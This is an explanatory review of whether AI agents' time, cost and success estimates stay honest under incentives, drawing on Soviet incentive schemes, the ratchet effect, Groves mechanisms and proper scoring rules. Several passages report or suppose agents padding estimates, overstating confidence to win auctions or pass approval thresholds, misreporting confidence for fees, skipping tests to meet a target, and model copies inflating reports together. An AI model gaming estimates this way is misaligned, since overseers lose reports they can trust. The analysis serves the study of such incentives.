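# Do AI agents' time, cost and success estimates stay honest when the agents are judged by them?

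## How an estimate becomes a target

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools provided by a surrounding program called the harness. Agents now take on jobs that last minutes, hours or days, and the people who assign them want to know beforehand how long the work will take, what it will cost and how likely it is to succeed. The agent can estimate all three itself, before or during the task. Economists and accountants have long studied how people skew such estimates when their pay depends on them, but research on whether AI agents do the same is much newer.

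Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a function that mishandles dates, and the agent honestly estimates that the job will take 40 minutes, cost $2 and have an 80% chance of success. Whether the agent benefits from being honest depends on how the developer uses the estimate.

### Planning, choosing and judging

The developer may want the estimates only for planning. She sets aside 2 dollars, checks back after 40 minutes and keeps a colleague free for the one case in five where the repair fails. An estimate that is too high or too low makes her plan worse, and the agent gains from neither error. Company budgets also serve as plans that help the parts of a firm coordinate their work. Jensen (2003) points out in *Paying People to Lie* that this coordination requires unbiased figures.

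Now let her put the same job to several agents and take the best offer. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, built a test around this use. Before each of 93 software repairs they asked six models for their chance of solving it in one attempt and for the number of tokens the attempt would consume. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, and the usual unit of billing.) From the answers they computed a break-even bid, the lowest price an agent should accept if it collects the price only on success and owes a penalty on failure:

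$$b^* = \frac{\text{token cost} + \text{penalty} \times (1 - p)}{p}$$

Here *p* is the stated chance of success. With a penalty of 2 dollars, an agent that honestly estimates a cost of 2 dollars and an 80% chance of success bids 3 dollars. If it says 95% instead, the bid drops to 2.21 dollars. If it keeps 80% but halves its stated cost, the bid drops to 1.75 dollars. Lower bids win more jobs, so the selection rewards agents for understating time or cost, or overstating their chance of success. *Agora* (2026) describes a working system like this, in which agents bid for pieces of a larger task. Higher confidence improves a bid, while higher cost or a longer completion time weakens it.

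An agent that had to live on its earnings from bids would lose money by overstating its chances of success. At its true odds, it would lose about 63 cents a job on average on a contract at 2.21 dollars. Overpromising tempts bidders who value winning the job for its own sake or who can leave the loss to somebody else. Ozbas (2003) modelled managers who compete for a firm's money in this way and found that they exaggerate their projects' payoffs even when doing so may hurt their careers.

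Finally, the developer may write the answer down and grade the agent by it, counting a job as a good result if it comes in under 40 minutes and 2 dollars and a bad one if it goes over. The estimate has then become a target, a figure against which she later judges the result. An agent that expects to need 40 minutes now does better to say 60. Distorting an estimate to make the target easier to meet is called padding. If the developer accepts the 60, the agent has 20 minutes of slack, the gap between what it expects it can achieve and the easier target it has obtained. The agent can also understate its chance of success, but the gain shows only over many jobs. An agent that fixes 80 bugs out of 100 has beaten its forecast if it announced 60%, but only met it if it announced 80%.

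| Use of the estimate | Time (expects 40 minutes) | Cost (expects 2 dollars) | Success (expects 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging rewards padding | too high, say 60 minutes | too high, say 3 dollars | too low, say 60% |
| Choosing rewards overpromising | too low, say 25 minutes | too low, say 1 dollar | too high, say 95% |

Jensen criticizes firms for using one budget figure for several of these jobs. Managers whose bonuses depend on the budget ask for targets they can easily reach, and their superiors demand too much to correct for it. The budget then no longer gives anyone the information needed to coordinate the firm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

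Software engineers have tried to distinguish the uses of an estimate by giving them different names. *Buying time in software development* (2021) takes up Jørgensen's proposal to separate the effort a team has a stated probability of not exceeding, the effort it writes into the plan, and the "effort-to-win", which is whatever the client will accept. The stated probability matters because it can change an honest estimate considerably. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing within 40 minutes might need 70 minutes to be 90% sure, so a high estimate isn't necessarily padded.

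Selection mainly pushes agents to overpromise, but the table leaves out a reason for agents competing for work to under-report their confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) points out that an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and losing the job, because a user who turns an agent down never sees it fail.

All of this assumes that the agent has private information, meaning it knows something about the task or its own ability that the person judging it does not. If the developer also knew that the job takes 40 minutes, an estimate of 60 would not deceive them. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that agents can have such information even though there are few leading models and anyone can test them. Their reasons are that nobody can fully predict from a model's design which tasks it will solve and at what cost, and that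 an agent also includes a harness and an operator's data that outsiders cannot see. This is a good argument that the developer lacks the information, but it does not show that the agent has it. Their own measurements suggest that the agent often has little, since four of the six models forecast their success worse than a constant guess at the average pass rate would have.

### Errors without a motive

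An estimate can be far off even when nothing depends on it. Some of the error is random and goes in both directions. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on the same problems and found that token use on a single task varied by up to a factor of 30. Even an honest single-figure forecast can't match both ends of that range.

Other errors are consistently in one direction. Every model that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated its token use, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *AgentTime* that agents mostly overestimate their running time. Neither experiment rewarded the agents for these errors, though the low token counts could look like overpromising and the long times like padding. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) had models play a word-guessing game and state their chance of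 a close guess. The models overstated it by factors of 4.8 to 9.3, although only the guesses, and never the stated chances, decided which proposals survived to the next round.

Choosing the most attractive estimate can also introduce a bias that is easy to mistake for dishonesty. If ten agents make honest but noisy estimates and a developer picks the agent with the most attractive one, that estimate is probably too optimistic by chance. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. Language models show the effect too. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), 92% of the individual answers to which a model gave 80–90% confidence were correct. When the experimenters kept only the highest-scoring of 32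 candidate answers, accuracy in the same confidence range fell to 78%, even though the model had not changed how it reported confidence.

MarketBench has a case where bias alone had the same effect as deliberate overselling. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimates of its chance of success averaged 92.9%. It solved 80.6% of the tasks and won 84.6% of its simulated auctions. None of the other five models won more than 29.3%, though their pass rates were similar. Gemini did not place any bids itself. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated them afterwards from the model's answers to a plain question.

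The remaining kind of error is distortion caused by stakes, meaning whatever the agent gains or loses through its estimate. Researchers who study human projects have argued for decades over how to distinguish this distortion from other errors. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare two explanations of low cost estimates, that planners fool themselves and that they mislead the people who approve the money. Both explanations predict the same overruns, so the overruns alone can't show which is right.

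### The stakes test

With AI agents, a developer can test this more cleanly by keeping the task and the agent's information fixed, changing only the stakes, and checking whether the estimate changes. If the agent estimates 40 minutes when nothing depends on the answer and 60 when it expects to be graded against the estimate, the stakes account for the 20-minute difference, however long the task really takes. Estimates vary between runs, so the test needs many repetitions, but a steady bias is present in both conditions and cancels out in the comparison.

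Comparing the estimate with the outcome would be a poorer test of honesty, partly because honest estimates can be wrong. An agent that pads its estimate and is given 60 minutes may also use all 60, which makes the estimate look accurate.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, come close to the ideal design. They had a model produce an answer, supporting evidence and an initial confidence estimate, and kept all three fixed. Then they asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs, such as a reward if a coordinator ranked its contribution among the best. Because asking twice can itself change the reported confidence, they also repeated the question with no payoff and used that as the baseline. The models reported higher confidence when selection depended on it. Arghal and colleagues control the information more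 tightly by telling the model its true chance of success, so ignorance of its own ability cannot explain any gap between what it believes and what it reports.

Changing only the stakes in a prompt is harder than it sounds. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues of attitude in a prompt consistently raise the confidence models state. A prompt that announces a contest in rousing language therefore changes both the stakes and the tone, and a higher estimate might come from the tone.

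The test also misses any distortion already in the baseline, because it measures only movement from that baseline. If training has favoured models that sound confident, an agent could estimate a 95% chance of success both with and without stakes, and the test would find no distortion. To detect it, a researcher has to vary the stakes during training and compare the resulting models.

### What replaces pay

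A language model isn't paid, so its incentive to pad an estimate must come from something other than the bonus that leads a manager to pad a budget.

Training reward is the most direct way an estimate becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whether or not the agent wants the reward or knows about it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) describes tool-using agents whose score depends partly on the confidence they state. A right answer earns at least 1, while a wrong answer earns at most 0, and less if the agent was confident. If inflated estimates scored better, training would produce agents that inflate their estimates.

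Selection and approval act on an estimate when it is used. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents compete for a place among the few contributions that the coordinator passes on. Under approval, an agent may act only if its stated probability clears a threshold, so 79% and 81% can have very different consequences. Lovén and Tarkoma, in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), imitated approval by sampling several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest total score for the accuracy of its stated confidence and for getting past the threshold.

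The simplest substitute for a real incentive is to describe one in the model's instructions. Arghal and colleagues told a model it was an agent that earned a fee whenever the user delegated a task to it. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, according to figures they had given it. This is good evidence that a model will misreport its confidence to serve a goal in its instructions, but much weaker evidence about ordinary coding jobs, where nobody has mentioned fees.

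Models do not respond to every incentive. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers until a rational player would often have declined to answer. Several frontier models of the time almost never declined, and their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested a voting rule that rewards strategic people for telling the truth and found it about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote among four models. The paper's explanation is that models are "not strategic agents", but Zhou and colleagues' results make that hard to accept as a general statement. Researchers have to establish a motive separately for each model and each stake.

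### The agent, its seller and the meter

The estimate of 40 minutes and 2 dollars usually involves two parties, the model and the company that sells its work. A company that charges by the token earns more when a job runs long, while one that charges a flat fee per job would prefer a short run. Either way, the company wants a quote low enough to win the customer. The model has none of these interests unless training or instructions supply them. If the company adds an instruction to quote low to the harness, the estimate will be distorted to serve the company's interest.

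The provider that charges for tokens often also counts them. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a provider charges a fixed price per token and the user cannot see which tokens the model generates. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In their example, a model names Damascus as the world's oldest city using two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could instead report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The user receives the same word either way and cannot tell how many tokens the model generated.

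The provider's profit on an output is its revenue from the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the actual tokens and the cost of working out a false report. Reporting extra tokens raises revenue without raising the generating cost, so it is profitable whenever the false report costs less to work out than the revenue it adds. Competition strengthens this incentive. A new provider can halve its price per token, report twice as many tokens, and earn the same on each answer while appearing cheaper.

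One defence would be to make providers publish the probability the model gave each token, so that a split the model would never have produced would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their procedure splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result still looks plausible, and reports the original tokens if it does not. On 600 prompts to a small Llama model, it overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model picked each token from the most likely candidates that together held 99% of the probability, and by up to 0.28% when they held 90%. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of checking.

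Those figures come from settings with a lot of randomness, like those people choose for creative writing. They show that a provider could use the trick, not that one has been caught doing so. They also concern output tokens, whereas Bai and colleagues found that most of the cost of agentic coding comes from input, so the same trick would add a smaller percentage to the bill for the date repair.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. They prove that a price summed over tokens removes the incentive to misreport only if it depends solely on the characters in the text. The provider's margin then varies between outputs, but the provider can keep the same average margin by setting the price per character to the old token price times the average number of tokens per character. A follow-up by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in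 Large Language Models*, instead proposes an outside audit, which exposed a misreporting provider after fewer than about 70 outputs while keeping the chance of accusing an honest one below 5%.

A provider can count tokens correctly and still inflate the bill by generating more of them than needed. Many services charge for reasoning that users never see, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a provider could pad this hidden text with irrelevant material. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) demonstrates five ways a provider can lengthen outputs with little loss of usefulness.

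So if the recorded cost of the date repair is $2.20, the agent may have guessed badly, it may have quoted low to get the job, or the meter may have overcounted. Running time is easier to protect than cost. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept their timer outside the container in which the agent worked, so the agent could look at a clock but couldn't see or change the recorded time.

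## Theory: payment rules that reward an accurate target

A bonus for meeting a self-reported target encourages managers to report a low one. Suppose the manager of a Soviet factory knows that it can make exactly 100 units this year. The ministry pays a bonus of 200 roubles, plus 1 rouble for each unit above the manager's reported target or minus 4 for each unit below it. Reporting 100 earns the manager 200 roubles, and reporting 120 earns only 120. Reporting 80 earns 220 for the same output, because the manager gains a rouble for each unit of capacity hidden from the ministry.

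Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, considered the obvious remedy of abolishing the target and paying only for output. Jensen later recommended something similar for company budgets. Weitzman thought this would work only where nobody needs to know the output in advance. Planners do need to know, especially for parts and materials that other factories use, because a shortage can be disastrous and an unexpected surplus is nearly worthless. The Soviet Union had recently introduced a rule that kept the target but was meant to remove the gain from hiding capacity, and Weitzman worked out its properties.

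### Paying for the promise

The reform began in 1971 and was mandatory for every enterprise. Planners first sent the enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus. The enterprise could then pick a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus moved by a fixed rate, *b*, for each unit of the change. Once the output was known, the enterprise gained a smaller rate, *a*, for each unit above the target it had picked and lost a larger rate, *g*, for each unit short. The tentative figures only add a constant. Without them, a report of *t* and an output of *y* earn

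$$\text{pay} = \begin{cases} b\,t + a\,(y - t) & \text{if } y \ge t \\ b\,t - g\,(t - y) & \text{if } y < t \end{cases}$$

Take *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *g* = 4, and the same factory with its 100 units:

| Report | Pay for the target | Adjustment for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −80 | 160 |

A unit the manager could make but doesn't report now earns 1 rouble instead of 2. A unit the manager promises but can't make earns 2 roubles and then costs 4. Reporting the true capacity therefore pays best, as it does whenever *a* is below *b* and *b* is below *g*. Soviet regulations kept *a* at least 30% below *b*, and *g* at least 30% above *b*. A payment rule under which reporting one's real expectation pays best is called a truth-inducing scheme.

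### The best report is a percentile

Few managers know their capacity exactly. Suppose one is unsure and considers raising the report by one unit. If output reaches the new target, the extra unit earns *b* instead of *a*, a gain of *b* − *a*. If output falls short, the extra unit earns *b* but costs *g*, a loss of *g* − *b*. The manager should keep raising the report until the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

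$$(b-a)\,P(y \ge t) = (g-b)\,P(y < t) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(y < t) = \frac{b-a}{g-a}$$

With rates of 1, 2 and 4, the best target to report is one the manager has a one-in-three chance of falling short of. A manager who thinks every output from 70 to 130 is equally likely should report 90, which earns 180 roubles on average, compared with 177.5 for reporting 80 or 100.

This manager expects to make 100 units on average but honestly reports 90, because the rule elicits a percentile rather than an average. A planner who mistook the report for an average would wrongly think the manager had padded it. The planner chooses the percentile by setting the three rates. Only the rates' relative sizes affect the report, so doubling all three leaves it unchanged.

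*The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models* (Hildebrandt, 1976) showed that the manager faces an old problem from inventory theory. A shop that orders too much is left with unsold goods, and one that orders too little runs out, so the right order depends on how the cost of one extra item compares with the cost of one missing item. Each unit of over-reporting costs the manager *g* − *b*, and each unit of under-reporting costs *b* − *a*.

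If the two costs are equal, the best report is the median. The planner elicits it by setting *b* halfway between *a* and *g*, for example with rates of 1, 2 and 3. To elicit the mean, the planner would instead need a penalty that grows with the square of the miss.

### The same rule for minutes and dollars

Weitzman suggested using the rule for government contracts too. His example was a pilot nuclear reactor, which a government might build partly to find out what such a reactor costs. The builder knows more about the cost than the government, but it has a reason to start with a high estimate if it must bear part of any overrun. Weitzman treats cost as negative output, so the signs in the rule reverse. The builder loses *b* for each dollar it asks for, gets back *a* for each dollar it leaves unspent and loses *g* for each dollar it overspends.

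Under this rule, say the agent that has to repair the date function starts with 200 points, and the rates are 1, 2 and 4. If it is sure the job takes 40 minutes and says so, it ends with 120 points. If it pads the estimate to 60 minutes or promises 30, it ends with only 100.

An agent that is unsure of a task's time or cost should report a figure that it has a one-in-three chance of exceeding. This figure is above the median, whereas for output the agent should report one below the median.

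| Rates *a*, *b*, *g* | Chance of missing the target | Output to report | Time or cost to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 in 2 | median | median |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 in 3 | 33rd percentile | 67th percentile |
| 1, 2, 11 | 1 in 10 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |

A percentile and a mean can differ greatly for jobs that occasionally go badly wrong. Suppose a repair takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten and 130 minutes the tenth time. The mean is 40 minutes, but the median and the 67th percentile are both 30. A developer who adds up a hundred of these 30-minute estimates to plan a month's work will be short by a quarter of the time needed, even though every estimate was honest.

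The percentile the developer should want depends on her costs, and Weitzman proposes setting each rate in proportion to the cost or saving it represents. For her, *b* represents the cost of keeping a minute free in the schedule, *a* represents what she saves when a reserved minute turns out to be unnecessary, and *g* represents the damage done by a minute she did not plan for. If a late repair holds up a release, *g* is large and she should want a cautious estimate. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set their rates.

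The rule does not apply to estimates of the chance of success. A single repair either works or fails, so its result can't fall slightly below an 80% forecast. Scoring such a forecast requires a different formula.

### Risk and effort

The percentile result assumes that the manager cares only about average pay. A manager who dislikes risk will report a lower output, or a longer time, than the formula gives, because they mind a shortfall more than they value an equal gain. Planners who don't know how strongly the manager dislikes risk can't tell how far the report is from the formula. They know only that the chance of meeting the target is at least (*g* − *b*)/(*g* − *a*).

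Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, found that a company can correct for the effect of risk aversion on sales forecasts if it knows its salespeople well enough to calculate that effect. The paper models a version of the three-rate rule that Gonik introduced for IBM's sales staff in Brazil. A salesperson sees whether the market is good or bad, forecasts sales and then decides how hard to work. Dislike of risk shifts the forecast by the same amount in both markets, so the company can subtract the shift and tell whether the market is good or bad.

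Chen also found that effort depends only on the middle rate, *b*. Hildebrandt had reached a similar result for a producer who chooses how much to spend on inputs. Whatever the other two rates are, the producer should spend until *b* times the output from one more dollar equals its own share of that dollar. Both results require that luck is simply added to output and that the producer chooses the effort or spending before learning what the luck will be.

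The limitation of the three-rate rule is that salespeople work exactly as hard in a good market as in a bad one. Chen compared the rule with a short menu of ordinary contracts, each with its own salary and commission, from which the salesperson picks one. The company learns about the market from this choice, just as it would from a forecast, and can offer a higher commission to salespeople in good markets. The menu made more profit in Chen's numerical comparisons, so the three-rate rule is not necessarily the most profitable way to get an honest forecast.

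Weitzman also considered a manager who can see a shortfall coming and work to close it. If the effort of making up a missing unit is equivalent to losing 3 roubles, which is less than the penalty of 4, the manager always closes the gap. The 3 then replaces the 4 in the formula, the fraction rises from one third to one half, and the manager who expects between 70 and 130 units reports 100 instead of 90. Output never falls below the report, so the planner gets a dependable number, but it is accurate partly because the manager worked to meet it.

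Weitzman could treat this as a benefit because he held the mix of products and inputs fixed. An agent about to overrun its 40 minutes might skip the tests to finish on time, and the three-rate rule would reward it for doing so if the developer does not check for tests.

Miller and Murrell argue in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations* that only one bonus function gives planners an efficient outcome, and that it determines how much every manager earns. If planners also care about how income is distributed, they have to include that in their objective, and then an optimal bonus function can no longer be found. Weitzman's analysis points to the same difficulty, because planners can scale all three rates up or down freely only if effort doesn't matter. If it does, each rate has to equal the social value it stands for.

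### Holding back today for an easier target tomorrow

The discussion so far assumes that the manager reports only once. Planners usually set a new target each year, based on the previous year's result. This produces the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because a good result this year would raise next year's target.

The tentative target and bonus now matter. Suppose the planner sets a tentative target of 90 units and a bonus of 180 roubles. A factory that reports and makes 100 units earns 180 + 2 × 10 = 200, as before. Having seen that 100 is possible, the planner makes it next year's tentative target and keeps the bonus at 180. The factory then earns only 180 for the same 100 units, which brings its two-year total to 380. If the factory instead reports and makes 90 units in the first year, it earns 180 and keeps the easier tentative target of 90. It can then earn 200 in the second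 year by reporting and making 100, so it receives the same 380 for making ten fewer units.

Weitzman knew that the reform did not remove this problem. Planners were supposed to fix the figures at the start of a five-year plan and leave them alone, which he thought would help, though he was not sure they would do so. In *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), he modeled an enterprise that knows how its targets will be raised and weighs higher pay now against tougher targets later.

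*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) drops the assumption that the payment rule is known in advance. The planner in its model can't make a binding promise about next year. An enterprise is either productive or unproductive, and only the enterprise knows which. In each of two years, the planner offers a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of output. A planner who knows that an enterprise is productive will leave it only enough profit to keep running. A productive enterprise therefore earns more than that in the second year only if the planner still thinks it may be unproductive.

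In the first year, a productive enterprise therefore compares the profit it gives up now by copying an unproductive enterprise's low output with the profit it would make next year if the planner mistook it for an unproductive one. It reveals its ability when the profit given up now is clearly larger and hides it when next year's profit is clearly larger. In a range between the two, it sometimes hides its ability and sometimes doesn't.

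The planner can encourage honesty by paying a higher rate in the first year, because a productive enterprise then gives up more pay if it copies the low output of an unproductive one. Freixas and colleagues work through an example in which costs rise with the square of output. If both years count equally and the productive enterprise is twice as productive as the other, their formula puts the necessary first-year rate at about 1.4 times what the planner would pay with full information. If it is only 10% more productive, the rate has to be about 3.3 times as high. Telling nearly equal enterprises apart is therefore expensive, and the planner gains little from it. Sometimes the planner does better by offering terms so poor that the unproductive enterprise shuts down for the year. A productive enterprise can then hide only by also producing nothing, which is less tempting than copying a low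 output.

A planner who can make binding promises never does worse than one who can't, because the first can promise to do whatever the second would have done. Holmström (1982), in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model*, analysed the Soviet scheme assuming that such promises hold. According to Freixas and colleagues, he showed that a procedure for revising targets is then generally better than a fixed target, despite the ratchet effect. They doubt that real planners can bind themselves like this. A new planner may ignore a predecessor's promises, long-term schemes are costly to design, and useful information keeps arriving, which the planner would have to promise either to ignore or to use in a set way.

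Later theorists disagreed about how much the ratchet matters. Laffont and Tirole (1988) allowed a continuous range of abilities instead of two, and found that concealment became more important. Hwang's *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* finds that the effect is stronger when the superior knows little about what the right target is. But *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) showed that managers hold back only under certain conditions, and that planners can even use the ratchet to learn how fast capacity is growing. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found, in both a model and a laboratory experiment, that competition in the labour market nearly eliminates the effect, though a Soviet factory had no rival ministry to work for. University lecture slides by Grigoriadis blame the ratchet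 effect for the reform's failure in practice, but slides are weak evidence for a claim about a whole economy.

### Several units and one resource

In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström recalls his job as a 23-year-old planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, collecting data from its factories for a model that would advise on investment. The factories wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their own plans would get enough money. The three-rate rule was not designed for this situation, in which one factory's report also takes resources away from others.

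Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found a payment rule that gives managers a reason to report accurately to head office. Each manager keeps the profit of their own unit and also receives the profit that head office expects the other units to make, based on everyone's reports. Each manager therefore gains exactly when the organisation as a whole gains. Head office also subtracts a fixed charge, which brings pay down to a sensible level without affecting anyone's choices.

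Suppose head office has one machine to give to either of two units. Unit A would make a profit of 30 without it and 80 with it, and unit B would make 50 without it and 120 with it. The machine adds 50 at A and 70 at B, so it should go to B. If both managers report truthfully, A's manager receives A's 30 plus B's 120, or 150 before the fixed charge. If A's manager instead claims that A would make 110 with the machine, head office sends it to A. A still makes only 80, so its manager receives 80 plus B's 50, or 130 before the fixed charge, which is 20 less than under a truthful report.

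The rule is vulnerable to collusion because each manager's pay depends on what the others report. If both managers add 20 to both of their figures, the machine still appears to add 50 at A and 70 at B, so it still goes to B and real profit doesn't change. But A's manager now receives 30 plus a reported 140, and B's manager receives 120 plus a reported 50. Each has gained 20 at head office's expense. Neither could have gained this alone, since inflating one's own figures only raises the other manager's pay. Groves rules out such deals by assuming that the managers act independently and exchange messages only with head office.

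Ordinary profit sharing would resist this trick. If head office can observe actual profits and pays each manager a share of the total, managers earn nothing extra by inflating figures when this changes no decision. Groves shows that profit sharing also makes honest reporting the best choice, and it requires less information from head office. However, every manager loses money when another makes a bad decision after the resources have been handed out.

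### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

Weitzman's assumption about risk may fit an AI agent better than it fits a manager. Reinforcement learning normally raises the average score, so an agent trained with the three-rate rule as its score has little reason to add a safety margin. But a slightly worse report lowers average pay by much less than pay normally varies. In the example with outputs from 70 to 130, an error of ten units cost 2.5 roubles on average, while pay for a single year has a standard deviation of about 33 roubles. An agent would need many training attempts to learn from such a small difference.

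It is less clear that the theory applies if the developer only describes the rule in the instructions, because the theory assumes an agent that works out which report pays best and wants the pay. Several of the models tested in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* did not change their stated confidence when the penalty for error rose, and an agent like that wouldn't move to a different percentile when the developer changed *g*. The developer could simply ask for the time the agent has a two-thirds chance of not exceeding. The payment rule helps only if the agent would otherwise gain by giving a different answer.

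The theory also assumes that the manager knows the range of likely outcomes. Fradkin and Krishnan's results suggest that agents often know little about their own chances of success. Training on the three-rate rule might improve an agent's knowledge, since better forecasts earn more, but no payment rule can make an agent report knowledge it doesn't have.

Managers hold back effort because work is tiring. AI agents have no obvious equivalent, since nothing suggests that a language model minds a longer job. A developer can create a similar incentive by penalizing the agent for the tokens or time it uses. Even without that penalty, an agent scored on meeting its target gains from any shortcut that meets it. Holmström warns that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and gives the example of Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

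A ratchet effect requires the agent to have a stake in later jobs. An agent that starts each job afresh, and whose training scores each job separately, gains nothing from an easier target next time. The company that sells the agent's work does gain, and can set up the agent to seek easier targets. Unlike Soviet planners, who could not run a factory through the same year twice, developers can run a copy of the agent on the same job several times, with no target, and see how long it takes. This reveals much of the private information on which the ratchet depends, but it means doing the job more than once.

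Groves's assumption of independence looks the most doubtful for AI agents. Copies of one model may inflate their reports in the same way without exchanging a message. A developer who trained one model to play every unit, and kept whichever version earned the most in total, would favour a version that adds 20 to all its figures. Miller and Murrell's objection matters much less in training, where nobody needs to care how reward is distributed among copies. It matters again when the payments are real money and the agents belong to different companies.

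## Theory: when the estimate also decides what happens

The Brier score is the most common formula for scoring a stated chance of success. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. An agent that says 80% scores 0.04 if the repair works and 0.64 if it fails.

If the agent believes it will succeed with probability *p* and states *r*, its expected loss is

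$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The agent's report can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the job. The other term is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. An agent that believes its chance of success is 80% expects to lose 0.16 if it says 80% and 0.1825 if it says 95%.

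Overstating by *d* therefore adds a penalty of *d*². The penalty is 0.04 for an exaggeration of 20 percentage points, 0.01 for 10 points, and only 0.0001 for 1 point. Such a small penalty for slight exaggerations does no harm as long as the agent has nothing to gain from them.

### A prize for passing a threshold

Suppose the developer now merges a repair without review if the agent gives it at least an 80% chance of working, and reviews it otherwise. Suppose also that a merge without review is worth 0.04 to the agent, in the same units as the Brier score, perhaps because its training rewards finished jobs as well as accurate forecasts. An agent whose actual estimate is 75% can report 80%, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0025 but gains it 0.04 from the merge.

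Zhou and colleagues state this as a general proposition. If overstating by *d* gets an agent selected, and selection is worth *b*, then the agent gains by overstating whenever *b* is greater than *ηd*², where *η* is the weight on the Brier score. A heavier weight narrows the range in which overstating benefits the agent but never eliminates it. If selection is worth 0.04, agents up to 20 points below the threshold gain by overstating when the weight is 1, and agents up to 2 points below it still gain when the weight is 100.

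Economists and computer scientists knew of this conflict before there were AI agents. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Paying the forecaster for accuracy does not guarantee an honest forecast, because slightly exaggerating the chance of rain may bring the family some business. The mayor can reduce the temptation by keeping the cutoff secret, but a forecaster who roughly knows it will still exaggerate when the chance of rain is close to it.

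### Raising the threshold

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what an overseer should do if she expects agents to overstate their chances of success. Their answer starts from her break-even point. Suppose she is a developer who can approve a repair without reviewing it. Compared with reviewing it, this saves her 4 dollars if the repair works and costs her 6 dollars if it fails. She breaks even at a 60% chance of success, so she wants to approve every agent whose true chance is above 60% and no others.

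Setting the threshold at 60% does not achieve this. An agent with a true chance of 50% would say 60%, giving up 0.01 to gain 0.04, and the developer would lose a dollar on average by approving it. Every agent with a true chance above 40% would get through. She should instead place the threshold so that an agent exactly at break-even pays as much for overstating as approval is worth:

$$\text{threshold} = 0.6 + \sqrt{0.04} = 0.8$$

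| True chance | Cost of claiming 80% | What the agent says | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 50% | no |
| 70% | 0.01 | 80% | yes |
| 90% | no need | 90% | yes |

The developer now approves exactly the agents she would choose if she could read their beliefs, even though many of them are lying. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a raised threshold works for every strictly proper scoring rule, but the right threshold depends on the rule. The logarithmic score, which scores an agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, penalizes this exaggeration more heavily. With the same break-even point and the same prize, the threshold would be about 73%.

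The developer could use a gentler rule and approve each repair with a probability equal to the agent's stated chance of success. Under the Brier score, every agent would then overstate by 2 points, which she could subtract to recover the honest estimates. But she would approve an agent with a 50% chance of success 52% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma show that no straight-line rule like this is best for the overseer when perfect sorting is possible. Any rule that sorts perfectly gives some agents a reason to overstate, so the best rule for her leads those agents to report dishonestly.

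She doesn't need a sharp cutoff, though. The probability of approval could rise steadily from zero at a stated 70% to certainty at 80%, and the same agents would win approval. A slower rise fails because agents just above break-even would state estimates too low to guarantee approval. But a slightly slower rise does little damage, since the developer's loss grows with roughly the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

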